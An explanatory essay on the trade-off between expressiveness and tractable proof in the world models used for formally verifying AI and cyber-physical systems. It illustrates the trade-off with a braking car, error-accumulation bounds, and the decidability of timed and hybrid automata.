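# Expressiveness versus tractable proof in choosing a world-model formalism

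## What are world models, specifications and proofs?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves acceptably. Engineers apply it to computer chips, operating systems and aircraft controllers, and some researchers want to extend it to AI systems that act in the physical world. A proof about such a system needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Researchers write the model in a *formalism*, a language with exact syntax and meaning. Formalisms differ in how much of the world they can describe and in how hard it is for a computer to settle questions about models written in them.

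*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety guarantee from three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. A *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure or tool that establishes whether a model meets a specification, ideally with a *certificate*, a mathematical object that others can check. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a controller's inputs to its outputs, for instance by showing that it sends the brake command whenever the radar reads under twenty metres. The verifier needs the world model to check outcomes, such as whether the car hits anything.

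The scheme predates its application to AI. A typical verifier, as described by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, an execution that breaks the property. Machine-learning researchers often use "world model" more loosely, for any learned predictor of what happens next. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that are formally analysable as well as predictive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction and describes them as still hard to build.

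### What a proof relative to a model establishes

A proof shows only that the specification holds if the world behaves as the model describes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that "all bets are off" when a system departs from its model, meaning that it has no guarantee left.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and its developers publish the conditions of that proof in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct (on ARM processors), that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved. It does not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. A failure could still begin in any of these places, but the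 list is short enough for a reviewer to work through, unlike the whole system.

A guarantee can also include a numerical allowance for error in the model. Suppose, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A policy that meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that runs ten times a second for an hour, *n* is 36,000, and even an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of only about 96.5 per cent, which is poor for a car.

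*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, but it doesn't make ε small, and evidence for ε has to come from measurement, outside the proof.

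A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a textbook theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum, meaning that there is one point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every *y*. If the order is reversed, so that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*, the statement becomes trivial, because *x* can be *y* itself. Proof-checking software accepts both as well-formed statements. In practice, *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports valid machine-checked proofs of statements weaker than the intended theorems. A car's specification could similarly be wrong without anyone noticing if it measured the gap to an obstacle from a sensor behind the windscreen instead of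 from the bumper.

### One car in four languages

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The simplest model is a finite table that divides the road into five-metre blocks and time into one-second steps, and allows speeds of zero, one, two or three blocks per second. A *state* is everything the model records about one moment. Here it consists of the number of blocks left, from zero (a collision) to ten, and the speed, which gives 44 states. A *transition* is a permitted move from one state to the next. If the controller holds the speed, the car advances by that many blocks. If it brakes, the speed first drops by one unit on a wet road or two on a dry one, but never below zero, and the car advances at the new speed.

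A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the observations so far. The policy in this example brakes at speed three when six or fewer blocks remain, at speed two when three or fewer remain, and at speed one when one block remains. Otherwise it holds the speed. If the car starts ten blocks away at speed three, following every possible transition shows that it can visit nine of the 44 states, none of which is a collision.

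That search determines *reachability*, which is whether a system ever enters a given set of states or, in other models, how likely it is to do so. A *safety property* is a requirement that the system never enters a bad state, so the car is safe exactly when the collision states are unreachable. A parked car is safe by this definition. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to mean the most important requirements, whatever their form. An *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, gives the same result without a search. For the car, the invariant is that at least four blocks remain at speed three, at least two at speed two, and at least one at lower speeds. Every transition the policy allows from a state that meets this condition leads to another state that meets it, and no such state is a collision.

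The table lists two possible results of braking without giving either a probability. This is *nondeterminism*, and it requires the verifier to show that the car is safe whichever result occurs each time, even if the road is always at its worst. A probabilistic model might instead give the road a one-in-ten chance of being wet at each step. It would support finer claims, but they would depend on that figure being right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism for human behaviour, by listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to cover them all. This becomes a problem in heavy traffic. Seshia and colleagues warn that a model broad enough to include everything other drivers might do is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

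The table cannot distinguish between two points in the same block or two moments in the same second. Adding clocks to the model solves the timing problem. Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced such models, called *timed automata*, in the early 1990s, as *Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems* (2019) recounts. A timed automaton has states, transitions and clocks. The clocks all advance at the same rate, and transitions can reset them or compare them with fixed numbers. The modeller can now specify that the brakes engage between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds after the command, and check whether a late radar message followed by slow brakes could cause a missed deadline. The clocks still cannot represent distance, because a clock always gains one second per second, while the gap closes at a rate that depends on the speed.

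Equations of motion supply what the table lacks. A differential equation specifies how fast a quantity changes at each instant. Here, the gap shrinks at the car's speed, and the speed falls at a rate that depends on the brakes. The controller still switches between holding and braking at separate moments, so the model is a *hybrid system*, which combines discrete steps with continuous change. It can express a claim about every starting distance, speed and braking strength at once, whereas the table covered only the listed values.

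Mitsch and Platzer give a small hybrid model of a water tank whose safety argument fits in a few lines. The controller reads the water level *x* and picks any flow from −1 litre per second, which drains the tank, up to (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *m* is the maximum level and ε now stands for the longest time until the next reading. The level then changes at the chosen rate until the controller runs again. In at most ε seconds it can rise by at most ε × (*m* − *x*)/ε, which is *m* − *x*, so the tank never overflows. The choice of flow is nondeterministic, so the proof covers any controller that stays within these limits. The proof also relies on the model's simplifications, such as ignoring the influence of the water level on the flow.

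In the richest version of the car, friction varies at random and the sensors are noisy. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model with visible states, chosen actions and random transitions. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden. The controller receives only sensor readings, perhaps from a radar that errs by a metre or two, and works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states the car may be in. Requirements can now be quantitative, for example that the chance of a collision stays below one in a million per trip. Seshia and colleagues expect automated driving to need hybrid models of the vehicle, quantitative requirements and possibly probabilistic models of the people around it.

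### What an algorithm can settle

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false claim proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A proof system is *complete* if it can prove every true claim of the kind it covers, which is much harder and sometimes impossible. Tool builders can accept some "unknown" answers, but not even one false "proved", because that would defeat the purpose of the tool.

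A class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if one algorithm answers every question in it correctly in finite time. Safety for finite tables is decidable, because the search must eventually run out of new states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some mathematical problems are not solvable, contrary to what David Hilbert had believed.

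The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose some algorithm H always decided this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "yes" and stopping if H returns "no". When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H's answer is that D halts, and halts if H's answer is that D loops. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists, and the halting problem is *undecidable*.

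The halting problem is *semi-decidable*, which means an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". If a program halts, you can confirm this by running it, but if it never halts, you wait forever and learn nothing. Proving safety can require confirming a "no". For example, a car's controller might have unlimited memory, run an arbitrary program, and drive into an obstacle when the program finishes. The car crashes exactly if the program halts. Simulation can therefore confirm a crash, but no general procedure can confirm, for every safe car of this kind, that it never crashes.

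None of this makes any particular car hard to verify, because undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable in this sense, since one of two trivial programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", answers it correctly. Proving which one is right may be easy. If the controller's program just counts down from ten, anyone can see that it halts. Automatic tools have proved termination for Windows device drivers, and they return "unknown" when they fail.

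Decidable classes of problems differ greatly in the time and memory they require, which complexity theorists measure against the length of the input. *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. *PSPACE* contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *EXPTIME* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, where the exponent may be a polynomial in the length. Each class includes the one before it, and P is provably smaller than EXPTIME.

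The input length of a world model can greatly understate the number of states it describes. Searching a table takes time roughly in proportion to the table's size, but engineers usually write compact descriptions instead, and a description with thirty yes-or-no variables already represents more than a billion states. The workflow in Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* includes a step for handling this problem. If the tool finds a counterexample, the user refines the model, the design or the property. If the tool runs out of memory, the user reduces the model and tries again.

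These are also worst-case measures, and the instances that arise in practice are often easier. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a proof of hardness used to be a reason to give up on a problem. Good tools now solve, or closely approximate, many practical instances of problems that are hard in general.

### Finding a proof and checking one

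Suppose somebody asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group is far easier, since it only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. The class *NP* contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. If P equals NP, whatever is quick to check is also quick to find, but whether they are equal was still an open question in December 2026.

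Proofs have the same asymmetry, in that checking one is easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the steps once, but a prover has to find them. In the car example, somebody had to think of the condition "at least four blocks at speed three", but confirming it was routine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can rely on a proof they do not understand if they understand the checker.

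Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. The limit on length matters for rich languages, where a class of claims can be undecidable. For such a class, no computable function of a claim's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, even if every true claim has a proof. If one did, a computer could decide the class by trying every proof up to the bound.

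### The design tension

Suppose formalism B can express everything formalism A can, and an algorithm can quickly translate models in A into models in B. Then any algorithm that settles every safety question in B can also settle every safety question in A. Added expressiveness therefore cannot make automatic verification meaningfully easier in the worst case, and it can make it harder or even undecidable. The proof for a particular car need not get any harder, but there may no longer be an algorithm guaranteed to find it.

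Moving to a less expressive language also has drawbacks. The modeller must either leave out whatever A cannot express or cover it with a cruder description that allows more than can really happen. Omissions make the proof less applicable to the real car, while crude descriptions can make it impossible to prove that a safe car is safe. Mitsch and Platzer still prefer a result about a simple model to a failed attempt on a complex one, provided that something checks whether the real system fits the model. A usable formalism must be rich enough to contain a model that covers every real behaviour relevant to the specification, and restricted enough that a person or a machine can find the proof for that model with the time and memory available.

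## What does a model lose when its language is too simple?

If a modelling language cannot express some feature of the world, a verifier's correct answer about a model of a car may not hold for the car itself.

### What goes wrong without each feature

Suppose two cars approach a crossroads at right angles, each travelling at 20 metres per second and each 10 metres short of the centre. One second later, each is 10 metres past it. A model that advances in one-second steps contains only those two moments, and the cars don't collide at either, so a verifier will prove them safe. But they meet at the centre after half a second. Shorter steps would catch this crash. But to rule out every crash between steps, the modeller needs a bound on how far the cars can move in that time, which is already a claim about continuous motion.

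Leaving probabilities out of a model tends to make the verifier too pessimistic. If the model lists "the radar fails" only as a possible outcome, a car with two radars is rated no safer than a car with one, because the verifier has to consider a trip on which every radar fails. If the model instead gives each radar a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a trip, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant sensors in automated vehicles. The result is wrong if one cause, such as heavy snow, can block both radars.

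In a language that has only probabilities, the modeller must supply a number even for things nobody has measured. Suppose a car crashes on one icy trip in a thousand and never on other trips, and the specification allows two crashes per 10,000 trips. A modeller who guesses that one trip in ten is icy gets a rate of one crash per 10,000 trips and can prove that the car meets the specification. If the true share is three in ten, the rate is three per 10,000 and the car violates the specification. A language that can express uncertainty without known odds, which economists call *Knightian*, lets the modeller write "between one and three trips in ten". The verifier must then cover the whole range, so it correctly finds no proof.

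When a language cannot mark a fact as hidden, the verifier may pass a policy that no machine can carry out. "Brake if a child is standing behind the parked van" works well in an MDP, where the controller sees the whole state, but a real controller cannot see a child behind a van. The MDP also gives the car no reason to slow down and look, because the controller already sees everything. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on learned models, describes a hypothetical robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle that is out of view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

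A language that is too simple can't separate a system's choices from those of other agents, who sometimes respond to what the system does. Suppose an automated car meets another car head-on in a narrow lane, and each must swerve east or west. They crash if they swerve to the same side. If the automated car can see the other's swerve before it moves, it is safe, because it has a safe reply to either choice. To state this, a language needs one kind of choice for the automated car and another for the other driver. With only one kind, the verifier must either check every combination and find a crash, or look for one combination that works and approve a car that is safe only if the other driver cooperates. Odds estimated from past behaviour can't replace this distinction, because behaviour can change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a record of a million safe test miles could stop being good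 evidence if people get used to automated cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

The same paper's formal definition of a world model can express most of these features. For each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The distributions express chance, the set expresses Knightian uncertainty, and separating observations from states allows for hidden facts, but time still moves in discrete steps. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on a more general language through a programme directed by Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann described a common foundation for models that may be discrete or continuous, random or nondeterministic, with both known and unknown odds. Many specialised languages already exist, but Ammann argues that committing to any one of them would limit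 the range of applications too early.

### Modelling people without predicting them

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, because such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They therefore propose modelling people nondeterministically. Such a model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, each of which may be probabilistic, and it stays interpretable because it does not predict which one will occur.

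The larger the set of possible behaviours, the more cautiously the car must drive. Suppose pedestrians can move in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the car loses five metres per second of speed for every second of braking. From 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car takes two seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian can cover six metres. If people are walking two metres from the lane, the car must stay below about 3.3 metres per second (12 km/h) to guarantee that it can stop before one of them steps in front of it. That is too slow for most drivers. To let the car go faster, the modeller has to exclude some behaviours from the set, perhaps by assuming that nobody on the pavement runs into the road without warning. This is usually true, but the proof now depends on it. With nondeterminism, the modeller doesn't have to estimate how likely each behaviour is, but still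 has to decide which behaviours are possible.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Some levels use *causal* models, which describe what would happen if somebody intervened to change a variable.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
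| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have written. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
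| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

Level 5 suits claims that need no facts about the surroundings, such as "the controller never commands full throttle and full braking together". It cannot support "the car never hits anything", because it does not rule out a tree falling on the bonnet. A single system can use different levels for different parts, such as strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of society.

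The ranking concerns grounds for trust more than expressive power. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach level 4 or 5, and probabilistic programs written by language models to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit. The estimate for hand-written models seems generous, because an engineer can write a neat model without any proof that it agrees with physics, as the five-metre blocks in the car table show.

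### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space can make a specification easier to express and verification more tractable, but may make predictions less accurate. Their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ gives an idea of how much inaccuracy a guarantee can tolerate. It multiplies the chances that the model is right at each of n steps, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 0.37 after a million steps.

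A controller that runs ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the guarantee at 99 per cent for that long, ε has to be about one in a hundred million. Confirming this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 million independent steps without an error, or almost a year of continuous driving in conditions that match later use.

The multiplication also requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step *given that none has occurred so far*. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could each occur in different runs. The guaranteed chance of a run without errors is then only 1 − *n*ε, which is zero in this example.

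Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a corresponding theorem for Markov chains, models with random transitions and no choices. Roughly, if every move in one chain has a counterpart in the other that is at most ε less likely, the two chains' probabilities for any observable event within *k* steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and no smaller bound holds in general. They also warn that under a weaker definition of closeness, the error in a reachability probability can approach 1 within two steps, however small ε is.

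Even the stronger kind of closeness may guarantee nothing about questions with no time limit. Suppose the car never crashes in the model, but in reality crashes with probability ε at each step. The chance of an eventual crash is then zero in the model and one in reality. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows that a known bound for such questions is the best possible.

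The figure of 0.37 is a lower limit, since many model errors do no harm, and a richer language can raise it by reducing ε. A model in which braking always cuts speed by exactly six metres per second each second is wrong at nearly every stop. A model that allows anything from four to eight is wrong only when the braking falls outside that range. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. This reduces *n* for each guarantee, but the risk still accumulates over successive periods unless something catches errors in between, such as a monitor that compares observations with the model.

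### What learned world models can tell us

Many learned world models are black-box predictors, which puts them at level 1. A low error rate on typical data does not provide a usable ε, because planners do not choose typical actions. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it can favour those about which the model is too optimistic, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose a model is right about 999 of 1,000 manoeuvres and wrongly predicts that the last is the quickest safe one. Its error rate on random manoeuvres is one in a thousand, but a planner looking for the quickest safe manoeuvre will choose that one every time.

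Learned models may also discard facts that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system needs to know to act safely. Models that generate video make more of their predictions visible, but errors in the physics can be hard to notice when the pictures look realistic.

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, separates prediction from assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Assurance requires knowing how worse visibility would change the car's safety, a causal question that correlations alone do not settle. Zou adds that the assumptions and operating limits behind a safety claim often remain outside the learned model. *Foundation World Models for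 Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* points to research on learning world models with measurable abstraction error. This research could fix some of these problems by providing the missing ε, though presumably only for conditions like those in which researchers measured it.

### Is accuracy the real limit?

Some critics think problems like these make proof a poor use of effort. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

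The full argument, which also draws on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, has four premises. First, a proof about outcomes needs a model of everything that affects them. Second, for the most serious threats, this includes human bodies, minds and societies, which science only partly understands. Third, nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. Fourth, AI will not fill these gaps in time. If all four are true, any guarantee covers only a rough approximation of the world, and safety depends far more on the model's accuracy than on the proof.

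A proof must cover everything relevant to its claim, but designers can choose claims to which little is relevant. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of proving that every sequence a DNA synthesiser makes is safe for humans, which is far beyond current biology. Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar goal, an AI system that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. They also propose a much easier target, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That proof needs a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body. Biologists still have to get the list right, and it will not contain a pathogen that nobody has thought of. A list of permitted sequences would avoid this problem but block useful new sequences.

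Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that science is incomplete by arguing that current physics is accurate in the conditions that matter for today's AI systems. However, they accept that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells, and they expect models built up from physical laws to require an immense amount of computation. The objection is therefore minor for a model of brakes but serious for a model of an epidemic.

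A range of starting conditions can be enough to put limits on the outcome. If a car is travelling at 19 to 21 metres per second and braking slows it by at least 5 metres per second each second, it stops within 21²/(2 × 5), or about 44 metres. This method fails for systems in which small differences grow quickly, such as the weather, because the range soon includes almost every possible outcome.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as confidence in the model falls. This stops the guarantee from overstating safety but doesn't make it useful, since a proof that the risk of disaster is below 60 per cent would help nobody. The second is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less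 convincing, because an attacker can choose a plan with few surprises and need only predict that one, whereas a safety proof must cover every route to harm. The attacker's model might also exist only as the weights of a neural network, which nobody could audit.

Recent evidence on whether AI can supply the models is mixed. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, using a language that allows several players, chance and hidden states. Each language model made three attempts per game with reasoning turned off. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check of internal consistency, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference models. The most common problem was extra structure. In one game, for example, Claude Opus 5 invented bid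 levels that the rules excluded and produced a formal model with 101 states. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison also penalises reasonable differences in detail.

The same researchers tested 11 open-ended scenarios, such as decisions about scarce resources. Claude Opus 5 included chance in 10 of its 11 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. Both had a language that could express chance, so the difference came from how they interpreted the scenarios. A verifier could work with either set of models but could not determine which was closer to the truth.

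The critics are therefore largely right about claims that depend on bodies, minds or markets, where a better prover will not help without a better model. Their argument is much weaker for systems engineered to be predictable, where finding the proof can be the harder part. ARIA's programme has moved towards such systems. It had concentrated on controlling physical systems, but in an interview ARIA (2025) described a wider toolkit that would also include software and hardware verification, and Ammann says applications will focus first on cybersecurity. Ammann's stated reasons are urgent need and strong potential for progress, rather than doubts about physical models.

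## Why does mixing continuous motion with discrete switching defeat automatic checking?

Engineers can often model a brake or a boiler accurately, but a verifier may still be unable to determine whether the model is safe. Such models are usually hybrid systems, and even for some very simple classes of hybrid system, no algorithm can answer every safety question. The classes with such an algorithm leave out features engineers often need.

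### Hybrid automata

The standard way to write down a hybrid system is a *hybrid automaton*. Krishna and Trivedi (2015) define its parts in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The automaton has a finite number of *modes*, which for a thermostat could be "heating" and "off". In each mode, a *flow* specifies how the variables change over time. The temperature might rise by 3 to 5 degrees an hour in "heating" and fall by 1 to 2 degrees an hour in "off". A *guard* is a condition for switching modes. The heating can come on at 19 degrees or below, and go off at 21 or above. Each mode can also have a condition for staying in it, such as a rule that the heating can't remain off below 18 degrees.

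A *reset* gives a variable a new value during a switch. If the boiler must stay off for five minutes between uses, the automaton sets a timer to zero when the heating goes off, and the guard for switching on also requires the timer to read at least five minutes.

A state of this automaton consists of a mode, a temperature and a timer reading. The temperature can take infinitely many values between 19 and 20 degrees, so a verifier cannot check the states one by one, though it could for the car table.

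### Sorting clock readings into regions

Timed automata, whose only variables are clocks, also have infinitely many states. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill sorted the clock readings into finitely many classes, called *regions*. They assumed that guards compare clocks with whole numbers, since changing the time unit can always make this true. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, on which clocks show exactly a whole number, and on the order of the fractional parts. Once a clock has passed the largest number that any guard compares it with, its exact reading no longer matters.

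Suppose clock *x* reads 0.3 and clock *y* reads 0.7. The whole-number parts determine which guards hold now, and the order of the fractions determines that *y* will reach 1 before *x*. If the clocks read 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the same guards hold and *y* still reaches 1 first. Any sequence of switches possible from one pair of readings is therefore possible from the other, at slightly different times. The verifier can replace the readings with their region and search a finite table of modes and regions.

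For a set *X* of clocks, the number of regions is at most

|*X*|! · 2^|*X*| · ∏(2*c* + 2),

where |*X*| is the number of clocks and the product has one factor for each clock, with *c* the largest number that a guard compares it with. The factorial counts the possible orders of the fractional parts, and the power of two allows for ties. Each factor 2*c* + 2 counts the whole numbers from 0 to *c*, the gaps between them, and everything above *c*.

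For one clock with *c* = 2, the bound is 1 × 2 × 6 = 12. The true number is six: the three exact values 0, 1 and 2, the two gaps between them, and everything above 2. For three clocks with *c* = 10, the bound is 6 × 8 × 22³ = 511,104, which the verifier must multiply by the number of modes. For ten such clocks, the bound is about 10²³, too many for any computer to list.

The verifier doesn't have to list all the regions. It can guess a path one region at a time, keeping only the current region in memory, and a standard theorem converts this guessing procedure into an ordinary algorithm that also uses only polynomial memory. Alur and Dill proved that reachability for timed automata is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE translates quickly into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would exist only if P equalled PSPACE, which few researchers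 expect. The problem is just as hard if the clocks tick in whole seconds, so continuous time is not the source of the difficulty. Krishna and Trivedi report that tools that handle many regions at once perform well in practice on medium-sized applications.

### How an automaton can run a computer program

If variables can rise at different constant rates and guards can compare them with one another, an automaton can imitate a *two-counter machine*, a program with two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. The program's instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, test whether a counter is zero, or halt. These machines can carry out any computation, so the halting problem is undecidable for them too.

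The automaton stores a counter value *n* as the number 2⁻ⁿ, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 1/2, 2 becomes 1/4, and so on. Adding one to the counter then means halving the stored number. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2018), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, do this with four variables. Two of them, *x* and *y*, rise by 1 per second, while *z* rises by 2 and *w* by 3. If the counter holds 3, *x* starts at 1/8 and the others start at zero:

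| Step | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until *x* = *w* (1/16 of a second) | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Reset *x*, *z* and *w* | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until *y* = *z* (another 1/16) | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Reset *y*, *z* and *w* | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counter now holds 4. The same steps halve any starting value *d*. The variable *w* catches *x* after *d*/2 seconds, because *d* + *d*/2 = 3 × *d*/2. By then, *y* has reached *d*/2. After the reset, *z* takes another *d*/2 seconds to catch *y*, while *x* rises from zero to *d*/2.

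Subtracting one from the counter means doubling *x*, which is easier. From the same starting position, *z* catches up with *x* after *d* seconds, when both equal 2*d*, and the automaton then resets everything except *x*. The counter is zero exactly when *x* equals 1 at the start of a round. The second counter has four variables of its own. While a counter is not in use, its variables go through a similar round that returns *x* to *d*.

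The automaton can therefore carry out every instruction of the machine. If the modeller labels the mode for "halt" as a collision, the automaton can reach a collision exactly when the program halts, so reachability is undecidable for such automata.

Regions cannot help here, because 1/8 and 1/16 both lie between 0 and 1 but represent different counter values, on which the program may act differently. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) observes that in a similar construction, the unlimited memory comes from how densely the real numbers are packed, not from how large they can grow. To store a counter value of 100, the automaton must distinguish numbers that differ only around the thirtieth decimal place. No sensor could do this, which suggests that ignoring such fine distinctions might make verification possible again.

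### The border of decidability

Henzinger and colleagues used *rectangular automata* to map the border between systems that can be checked automatically and those that can't. In each mode of a rectangular automaton, every variable's rate stays within a fixed range, and guards compare variables only with constants. Their example is a water tank in which the level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. The thermostat is also a rectangular automaton. Reachability for rectangular automata is undecidable, and Henzinger and Raskin (2000) consider it the problem that best shows the limits of algorithms for hybrid systems.

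Reachability becomes decidable, and PSPACE-complete, if the automaton is *initialized*, meaning that whenever a switch changes a variable's range of rates, it also resets that variable. The algorithm converts such an automaton into a timed one. It first replaces each variable with two others that track its lowest and highest possible values, one changing at the lowest permitted rate and the other at the highest. It then rescales these into clocks. For example, a level that rises from zero at 3 centimetres per second reaches 12 centimetres when a clock reaches four seconds.

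Rescaling also shows why the resets matter. Suppose the level rises at 2 centimetres per second until it reaches 6 centimetres, then at 1 centimetre per second. At 6 centimetres, the matching clock reads three seconds for the first rate but six for the second, so it would have to double at the switch. If the switch resets the level, the old reading no longer matters. Otherwise the automaton can double a number, an operation that a counter machine needs.

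Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability becomes undecidable for timed automata if they have even one variable that can switch between two rates without being reset. One such variable is a *stopwatch*, a clock that the automaton can pause. The automaton can double *d* by letting a stopwatch that reads *d* run for another *d* seconds, which ordinary clocks can measure. To halve *d*, it picks any value, doubles it, and continues only if the result equals *d*. Wrong picks do no harm because reachability requires only that some run succeed. An earlier proof needed three stopwatches, and whether one was enough had been an open question.

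This is inconvenient because stopwatches are the natural way to measure how long a processor has worked on a task that other tasks interrupt. If nothing interrupts the task, an ordinary clock reset when the task starts is enough.

Comparing variables does not cause undecidability when they are all clocks, but Henzinger and colleagues showed that it does if even one of them rises at a different constant rate. Reachability can be undecidable even in systems with no nondeterminism. Krishna and Trivedi describe systems that divide space into regions and move in one fixed direction within each. Reachability for these systems is decidable with two variables but undecidable with three or more.

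Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for rectangular automata. This holds only for methods that must always give an answer, because reachability is still semi-decidable. A tool can compute the states the automaton can reach in one step, then two, and so on. It stops if it finds an unsafe state, such as a collision. It also stops if the set of reachable states stops growing, which proves the automaton is safe. Otherwise it runs forever.

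*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes the same difficulty in planning. When a planner fails to find a plan, we can't tell whether none exists or whether undecidability is the cause. Sarwar therefore looks for a proof that no plan exists within given bounds.

### Setting a time limit

A proof that covers only the next minute may be enough for a braking manoeuvre. Brihaye and colleagues proved that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease, even without initialization. This class includes stopwatch automata.

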